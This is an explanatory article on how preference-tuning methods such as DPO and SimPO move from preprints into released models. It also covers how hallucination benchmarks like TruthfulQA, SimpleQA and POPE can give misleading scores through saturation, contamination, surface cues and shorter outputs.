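# How preference-tuning papers are checked before their methods reach deployed language models

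## How does a preference-tuning method get from a preprint into a product?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust it to produce answers more like the better one. They use this stage to make chat assistants more helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers constantly publish new methods, usually first as preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Many of these papers report that a method reduces hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or brings a model closer to what its users want. Some of the methods are later used to train models that the public can use.

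### The stages of training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to make those answers more probable. SFT gives every token of an example answer the same weight (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). It uses only positive examples, so the model is not shown which answers are bad.

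A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. People or a strong model can do the marking. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, human labellers compared model outputs on prompts from users. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned those ratings into pairs by marking the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

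A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on preference pairs, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that a judge prefers the chosen answer with probability $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$. Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%; if the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

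In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training for reward alone can damage other qualities, such as grammar, so developers penalize the model for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF takes a lot of memory and compute. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates future reward. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *KTO* that RLHF is often unstable, and that it is slow largely because the model must generate answers during training.

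### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the RLHF objective, which is the expected reward minus a constant, beta, times the model's divergence from the reference model. That objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

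The best possible model, $\pi^*$, takes the probability that the reference model assigns to an answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

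$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\bigl(d(y_c) - d(y_r)\bigr)\right)\right], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the set of weights that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, typically the SFT model. $d(y)$ is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, and it measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Beta ($\beta$) is a positive number the developer picks, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is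 the function defined above.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer.

| Answer | Log-probability, model in training | Log-probability, reference model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | +3 |
| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 |

The gap between the two changes is 3 − (−2) = 5. With beta at 0.1, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss for this pair is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Training has therefore reduced the loss for this pair.

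The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. Suppose instead that the chosen answer had fallen to −47 and the rejected one to −55. The changes would be −2 and −7, so the gap would again be 5 and the loss 0.474, even though the model had become *less* likely to write the chosen answer. Lambert warns of this in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training and points to a DPO run on a small model, Olmo 1B, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen answers could still drift down.

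Beta determines how far the model must move to reach a given loss. To bring the example pair's loss to 0.474, the gap must be 50 when beta is 0.01, 5 when beta is 0.1, and 1 when beta is 0.5. A smaller beta therefore lets the model move further from the reference model, with a greater risk of over-optimizing on the pairs. The learning rate separately sets the size of each update to the weights, and DPO works with very small values. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one fortieth of their rate for SFT. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, used the same rate and described it as required for stable and effective DPO training.

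### How the variants change the loss

Most later methods change one or two parts of this formula. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap that was 5 in the example.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces this with $\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$, where $\tau$ is a setting. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) says the change is meant to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption and the tendency to overfit that comes with it in DPO. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target gap is 5, so the example pair has an IPO loss of zero. Widening the gap further would raise the IPO loss but continue to lower the DPO loss.

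Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Its loss compares each answer's change in log-probability with a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and adds a term to the SFT loss that favours higher odds for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. *ORPO* (2024) therefore combines SFT and preference tuning in a single run.

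Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also works without a reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not decide the comparison, and subtracts a margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen answer should win:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5, more than twenty times the 0.1 that Tunstall and colleagues chose for DPO. The letter is the same but it scales a different quantity, so a developer cannot carry a good setting over from one method to the other.

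### What a benchmark-driven paper contains

*SimPO* has the parts that readers will find in most papers of this kind. There is something new, here a loss and elsewhere often a dataset. There are a few open models, small enough to train many times over: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, each from two different starting points. There are baselines, meaning the existing methods or untouched models that serve as the comparison. Meng and colleagues used the SFT model and eight other methods, DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO among them. And there is a results table. These are three of its rows for one of the four set-ups, in which Mistral had gone through SFT on open data:

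| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 7.3 |

All three benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. A win rate is the share of comparisons with a fixed rival model that the judge decides in favor of the model under test. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. The paper's abstract reports a gain over DPO of "up to 6.4 points" on AlpacaEval 2. This is the difference between 21.5 and 15.1 above, the largest of four gains, the smallest of which is 3.8. The same models show no difference on MT-Bench.

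Good papers add an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to measure its effect. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the AlpacaEval 2 score in this set-up dropped from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's. They also entered a model based on Google's Gemma 2 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. It rose from 36th to 25th.

### From preprint to released model

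A preference-tuning method usually moves from preprint to product in several overlapping stages. Public code follows the preprint and lets outsiders run the method. A training library, a shared software package, then lets people use it without reading the derivation. An open recipe specifies what the loss leaves undecided: the starting model, the preference pairs, beta, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. A laboratory with its own model runs its own ablation, training with and without the method, and uses the method in the model it releases if the results justify it.

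DPO went most of the way from preprint to product in about five months. *Direct Preference Optimization* appeared as a preprint on 29 May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most open models described by their makers as aligned had gone through SFT alone. The core of the DPO loss takes four lines of code, but by Lambert's account, people didn't find data and settings that made it work until about the autumn. Lambert was in a position to know, having co-authored the papers behind both of the models that followed.

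The first was Zephyr-7B, which a team at the company Hugging Face described in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues took Mistral 7B, ran SFT on about 200,000 filtered dialogues, and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback pairs with the training library TRL. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. The model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and had gone through full RLHF. The team also published the code, data and full settings, which mattered as much as the score because some of the choices were far from obvious. After one pass of DPO, the model already ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which is ordinarily a reason to stop, but the best MT-Bench result came after three passes. An ablation also showed that DPO could not replace SFT. On MT-Bench, SFT alone scored 6.64, DPO alone scored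 4.76, and one pass of each scored 7.00.

In November the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Tülu 2. Ivison and colleagues reused Zephyr's settings and were surprised to find that they worked for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Training at that size took about seven days. They also ran an ablation at that size, comparing the model with and without DPO. With DPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval, the older version of the chat benchmark, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. The score on TyDiQA, which tests question answering in many languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and the average over all tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. Their summary that DPO improved open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities" fits most of the tests but not TyDiQA.

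The Tülu 2 paper reported that the UltraFeedback dataset included prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving any model trained on UltraFeedback. A month earlier, the Zephyr paper had reported that its model, which was trained on UltraFeedback, had the highest TruthfulQA score among the 7-billion-parameter models it compared.

Both models were released before December, when the DPO paper appeared in the main track of the NeurIPS conference. DPO has since become routine in open models. *Tulu 3* (2024) includes a separate checkpoint from its DPO stage, and Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as models that used DPO or a close relative in 2025. LFM2 combines DPO with length normalization, and Nemotron 3 combines it with a second loss, so a product may use one idea from a paper rather than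 the method as published. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) make a related point about the work on Olmo 3, which is that researchers study preference tuning on its own, while in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline. Lambert thinks DPO matters less for the strongest models, because most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can reach higher performance.

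### Spurious gains

At every stage of this route, someone decides whether to carry on partly from benchmark scores. A spurious gain is a benchmark improvement that does not come from the improvement in behaviour that the paper claims. The numbers in the table may be perfectly accurate. It has four main sources:

- **A flawed test** gives credit for something other than the behaviour it is supposed to measure, as TruthfulQA can once its prompts have entered the training data.
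- **A changed answering style** can lift a score without better content, and Tunstall and colleagues concede that GPT-4 as a judge is known to favour verbose answers, even potentially incorrect ones.
- **A weak baseline** makes a new method look good because the old one ran with poor settings, a real danger given that Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial for every method they tried, DPO included.
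- **Noise** comes from small tests and from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and Meng and colleagues suspect it behind minor differences on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

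## What do hallucination benchmarks measure, and which no longer separate good models from bad?

Papers that report less hallucination after preference tuning mostly use the same few public benchmarks. These include TruthfulQA, HaluEval and SimpleQA for text, and CHAIR, AMBER and POPE for models that also take images. In some, the model writes an answer, while in others it chooses between ready-made answers or judges an answer from another source, so a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to the others.

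Saturation, contamination and invalid items can all make benchmark scores misleading. A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model's training data included the questions or answers. An invalid item is a question that has a wrong or ambiguous answer key, or that a model can answer correctly from surface cues in wording or length, without knowledge of the subject. Saturation hides real improvements, but contamination and invalid items are worse for a paper's claims because they can make a method appear to improve a model when it doesn't.

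### TruthfulQA and its four forms

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They tried their first questions on GPT-3 and kept the 437 that it did not consistently answer correctly. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test. The benchmark therefore targets the weak points of one early model.

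In the original form of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant with internet access reached 94% and 87%.

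The multiple-choice forms are easier to run, because the model writes nothing. In MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model earns the point if it gives the true answer the highest probability. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false answers 0.04 and 0.03. Its MC2 score for the question is 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30%. It also fails MC1, because a false answer has the highest probability. Many later testers instead show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, which is a different task, though they use the same name for it. The binary form, introduced in 2025, offers one true and one false answer for each of 790 questions.

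The probability-based scores, MC1 and MC2, are particularly weak tests of preference tuning because they are calculated from the log-probabilities of given answers, the same kind of quantity that DPO changes. Training can therefore shift probability between the listed answers without much effect on what the model writes when a user asks the question.

### Factuality and hallucination

TruthfulQA tests for what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, false statements to which a model assigns high probability because its training text contains them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often mistake TruthfulQA for a hallucination benchmark when it measures factuality. It defines factuality as agreement with established knowledge about the world, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or prompt.

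Hallucination and factual error do not always coincide. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though the Games were held there. By the same reasoning, a model that repeats a misconception from its training text is not hallucinating, although this is the error TruthfulQA is designed to elicit.

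Many researchers use "hallucination" more loosely, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that two widely cited surveys count factual errors as hallucinations. The distinction between the two still matters for reading a preference-tuning paper, because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invented content but adds no knowledge. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a passage names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but may be factually wrong. A method that rewards either faithfulness or factual accuracy can harm the other.

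The stricter definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They also ask models about things that do not exist, where the right response is to say so.

### HaluEval, SimpleQA and newer question sets

In HaluEval, a model reads background knowledge, a question and a candidate answer, then judges whether the answer contains a hallucination. A language model wrote the false answers. The score is the share of correct judgments, so it measures how well a model recognizes hallucinations, not how often it produces them.

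OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024, consists of short factual questions on obscure subjects. A grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and does not attempt 20, the shares are 40% and 50%, and F1 is about 44%. If it had not attempted the 40 it got wrong, F1 would be about 57% with the same number of correct answers.

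In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answer keys, lopsided topics and heavy repetition in the original 4,326 questions, 119 of which asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and answer types, and dealt with conflicting sources. They also dropped 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI crawlers.

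Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0% to 58.4% after the team resolved conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers, so about four points of the model's apparent failure had come from flawed questions. The team then discarded questions that all the leading models got right, which left 1,000 questions and lowered the score to 55.6%. Discarding these questions leaves room for scores to improve, but it also means that the score doesn't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

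Newer test sets are designed to be closer to ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a test whose questions reflect the interests of many users and were filtered for difficulty. Wikipedia must support every answer, and the facts must be permanent or tied to a date. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining, so a wrong guess scores worse than no answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

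### Image benchmarks

CHAIR checks a model's description of an image against a list of the objects in the image. It reports two hallucination rates. One is the share of named objects that are not in the image, and the other is the share of descriptions (or sentences) that name at least one such object. If a description mentions a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car, but the image has no car, the object rate is 25% and the description counts as hallucinated. The object labels usually come from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs annotated for 80 classes of object.

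AMBER applies the same idea to about 1,000 newly annotated images and adds coverage, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. Coverage matters because a model can lower its CHAIR rate by naming fewer things. AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Its overall score is the average of two numbers, the F1 on those questions and 100 minus the CHAIR rate. An F1 of 80 and a CHAIR rate of 8 give an overall score of 86.

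POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) pairs it with MME-Hall, a similar test that also covers counting, position and colour. The usual version of POPE has six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO images. Three are about objects labelled as present. The other three are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways: at random, because they are common in the collection, or because they often appear alongside the objects in the image. The last method produces the hardest questions, since a model that guesses from context will tend to say yes. POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects the model confirms). A model that said yes to everything would score about 67%.

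Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel every image. Among questions with "yes" as the official answer, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the "no" questions the figures were only 1.7% and 4.3%. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. These are four of them, with F1 averaged over the three versions of the test:

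| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 after relabelling (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The model that fell from first to tenth answered yes more often than the three that rose. This is expected given the label errors, because when a label wrongly marks an object as present, answering yes counts as correct. Preference tuning can easily make a model more or less likely to answer yes, which would change its score on the original labels even if it recognized objects no better.

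### How much room is left at the top

| Benchmark | Recent top result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, binary form | Close to the human baseline | Saturated for strong models |
| POPE | 90.1% F1 in April 2025, with 17 models within 4.4 points | Close to saturated |
| SimpleQA Verified | 94% in late 2026 | Nearing its ceiling |
| AA-Omniscience | 54 on a scale from −100 to 100 in late 2026 | Still separates models |

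The table omits HaluEval because its main fault is invalid items, so a top score would mean little. CHAIR has no natural top score because its rates depend on the length of the description the tester requests.

Haas and colleagues count TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer in 100 pairs, the researcher disagreed with the benchmark's answer key on 7. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these were the researcher's own mistakes, but differences between models that both score above 90% could still result from disagreements over the answer key. Smaller models have more room to improve, so a paper that tunes a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may report a large gain on a test that is of no use to a laboratory with a stronger model.

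The best scores on SimpleQA Verified have quickly approached the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 of 55.6% in September 2025, and the research group Epoch AI now lists a best score of 94%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI now instructs models not to abstain, so that the score depends less on how readily a model guesses. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page.

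Scores on AA-Omniscience have also risen quickly but have more room to rise. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored just above zero, so their right answers barely outnumbered their wrong ones. A year later, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48. The highest plain accuracy is 68%.

A model can also score near the ceiling and still fail in ways users would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a whole family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks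 AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

*Humanity's First Exam* covers elementary tasks in general rather than hallucination specifically. Its failure rates are also high by design, because each original prompt was included only if at least one of five recent models failed it. But its scoring of repeated attempts would suit hallucination benchmarks well, since most of them ask each question once and cannot distinguish a model that always answers correctly from one that usually does. The image results are also relevant, because 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than on text.

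### Contamination

Bang and colleagues attribute TruthfulQA's saturation partly to its presence in training data. How this affects a preference-tuning paper's comparisons depends on which training data contained the questions. If they were in the pretraining data, the new method and the baseline usually both benefit, because they start from the same model. If they were in the preference pairs, only the methods trained on those pairs benefit, and their higher scores look like progress. This happened with UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Zephyr, which contained TruthfulQA prompts.

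Lin and colleagues set a stricter rule than most later users follow. They intended TruthfulQA only for zero-shot testing, in which the model neither trains on the questions nor sees examples of them in its prompt. For their own baselines, they also ruled out tuning any settings on the benchmark. By that standard, a developer who tries several values of beta and keeps the one with the best TruthfulQA score has invalidated the test, even if the training data contained none of the questions.

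Newer benchmarks have some defences against memorization. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, but they must then show that different versions give similar scores. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their prompts. Outsiders, who found the bad labels in POPE and SimpleQA, therefore can't check the rest for invalid items. Models can still memorize public questions. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified, so the meaning of a high score depends on which model earned it.

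### Answering without the question

An item can be invalid even if its answer key is correct, because the options sometimes give the answer away. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja studied 256 MC1 questions and found two tricks for finding the correct answer without reading the question.

The first trick is to rule out any option that implies another, because if it were true, both would be, and exactly one option is correct. The second is to pick the odd one out, since the false options often resemble each other.

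One of their examples asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. The options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana, and children losing their innocence. Weed and marijuana are the same thing, so neither can be the single correct answer, which leaves two options. Three of the four options involve drugs, so picking the odd one out leaves only the loss of innocence. The guesser uses the second trick because it leaves fewer options, and gets the right answer.

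Guessing at random would score 22.4% on these questions. Using whichever trick leaves fewer options would in theory score 79.6%. In Turner and Kurzeja's implementation, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks without seeing the question and scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which saw the questions, scored 60% at its release. Turner later noted a logical error that makes the 79.6% figure a slight overestimate.

HaluEval has a simpler flaw in that a response's length often predicts whether it is labeled a hallucination. In the question-answering part, Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 62.6% of the time by reading the material. Length also works for dialogue (82.6%) and less well for summaries (67.4%).

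The TruthfulQA team responded to a draft of the analysis by releasing the binary form. With only two options there is no odd one out, and the team tried to match the answers in format and length. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether that was enough. They described each of the 1,580 answers with six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on these numbers and tested it on pairs not used in training. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the count of negations was removed, accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

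Namjoo and colleagues prefer a second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true answer than to a randomly chosen false one. If three true answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier can't raise its AUC by always giving the more common label, as it can with accuracy.

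TruthfulQA's binary form had an AUC of 0.715. HaluEval's question-answering part had an AUC of 0.973, mostly because hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. The flaw spread to HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from that part of HaluEval. MedHallu, a medical test, had an AUC of 0.821. The problem is avoidable, since other benchmarks, such as PIQA at 0.509, were nearly free of it. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) had already reported that classifiers using single words and word pairs could predict the answers to several multiple-choice benchmarks.

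Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Qwen3 model, trained to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, reached 83% on the binary form. Such success doesn't always come from surface cues, because a model that knows about the world can often recognize a true sentence without the question. The negation cue may also come partly from the subject, since a negation can be the natural way to answer a question about a misconception.

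To clean the benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues scored every pair on how strongly it reinforces the cues. For each of the six features, they measured the gap between the true and the false answer. If the gap ran in the same direction as in the whole dataset, they multiplied its size by the classifier's weight for that feature; otherwise they counted it as zero. They added up the six results to get the pair's score. They then removed the pair with the highest score, retrained the classifier, recalculated the scores and repeated this until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. Finally, they put back any removed pair that did not push the AUC above this limit. The procedure kept 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. Retraining at each step was necessary, because removing pairs in a fixed order never got the AUC below 0.58.

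### Surface cues and preference tuning

Good evidence suggests that the cues have not badly distorted comparisons between models. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full benchmark and on the cleaned one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Rankings from random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full ranking, and 8% of these subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Cleaning therefore changed the ranking only a little more than dropping the same number of pairs at random.

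The TruthfulQA team similarly concluded that models tested without examples were probably not using the tricks on MC1 to a significant extent. They reasoned that if models were exploiting the extra options, capable ones should do better on MC1 than on the binary form, and nearly all did worse. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% on the binary form and about 69% on MC1. If the tricks doubled its success at guessing on MC1, it would score about 78%, still below its binary score.

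Neither result shows what happens when preference tuning changes one model's style. The 14 models range from distilgpt2, a small model from 2019, to Qwen2.5-14B, and differences in ability that large can remain visible even when scores are considerably distorted. Preference-tuning papers typically compare two versions of the same model that score a few points apart, and the 14 models included no such pair.

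A small shift in style could explain a gap of that size. About a quarter of the true answers in the binary form open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Suppose that in 160 of the 790 pairs only the true answer opens this way, and in 20 only the false one does. Before tuning, the model picks the true answer in 60% of each group, or 108 of the 180 pairs. Tuning then makes it favor answers that begin with "No", so it picks the true answer in 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 136 pairs. Its score rises by 3.5 points without the model having learned any facts.

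Training can pick up these cues. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new test pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of TruthfulQA's true answers and the true answer was a bare assertion. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. When trained on the full TruthfulQA, the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% of the pairs right, far below chance. When trained on the cleaned version, it got 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with the cleaned data, and none changed significantly on pairs written without regard to style. The experiment used small classifiers trained on TruthfulQA itself, so it shows that the cues are easy to learn but not that DPO on ordinary preference pairs teaches them.

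The TruthfulQA team point out that chat models score well above untuned models of similar general ability, and infer that later training makes models more truthful. That may well be right, but the gap could also arise because chat models hedge, qualify and correct the user more than untuned models do, and those habits match the true answers in TruthfulQA. Scoring a model on the 476 cleaned pairs before and after tuning would help to tell the two explanations apart, although a low AUC rules out only the six cues that Namjoo and colleagues measured.

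## Can a hallucination score improve when the model is no more accurate?

A hallucination rate can fall even when the model is no more accurate. The rate counts false statements, so a model can lower it by describing less of an image or by declining to answer hard questions. When an LLM judge gives the score, a model can also improve it by writing in a style that the judge rates highly. Preference tuning can also teach a model to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by their wording, without using the image in the prompt.

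Some of these changes are worth having, since "I don't know" is usually more useful than an invented date. But they differ from the improvement that most papers claim, and readers cannot distinguish the two from a table that lists only hallucination rates.

### Naming fewer objects

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested four public preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images as well as text. The four differ mainly in their preference data. RLAIF-V learned from feedback given by open models, and CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on the CHAIR benchmark. CSR learned from its own ratings, adjusted by a separate model that matches images to text. For HA-DPO, hallucinations were inserted into the rejected answers. Each model described the same 500 MSCOCO photographs.

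All four models hallucinated less than the original LLaVA but also left out more of what was there. In the original model's descriptions, 14.39% of object mentions were false, and coverage, which Lee calls recall, was 80.5%. RLAIF-V had only 3.39% false mentions, but its coverage was 68.4%, and it named 2.2 different kinds of object per description, compared with 3.2 for the original. None of the four models was significantly better than the original on Lee's F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage and counts each kind of object once per description.

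An F1 score sets how much a missing object counts relative to a false one. Lee's main method, recall-controlled evaluation, avoids this by measuring how far the original model's hallucination rate would fall if it simply stopped writing sooner.

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, which Lee used throughout, the model picks the token with the highest logit. Adding a constant, or bias, to the end-of-sequence token's logit makes the model stop earlier. If the best ordinary token after two sentences has a logit of 5 and the end-of-sequence token has a logit of 2, the description continues. With a bias of 4, the end-of-sequence token's logit rises to 6 and the description stops there. The bias changes nothing else, so the result is the opening part of the original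 description. Lee could therefore generate each description once and work out afterwards where any bias would have cut it.

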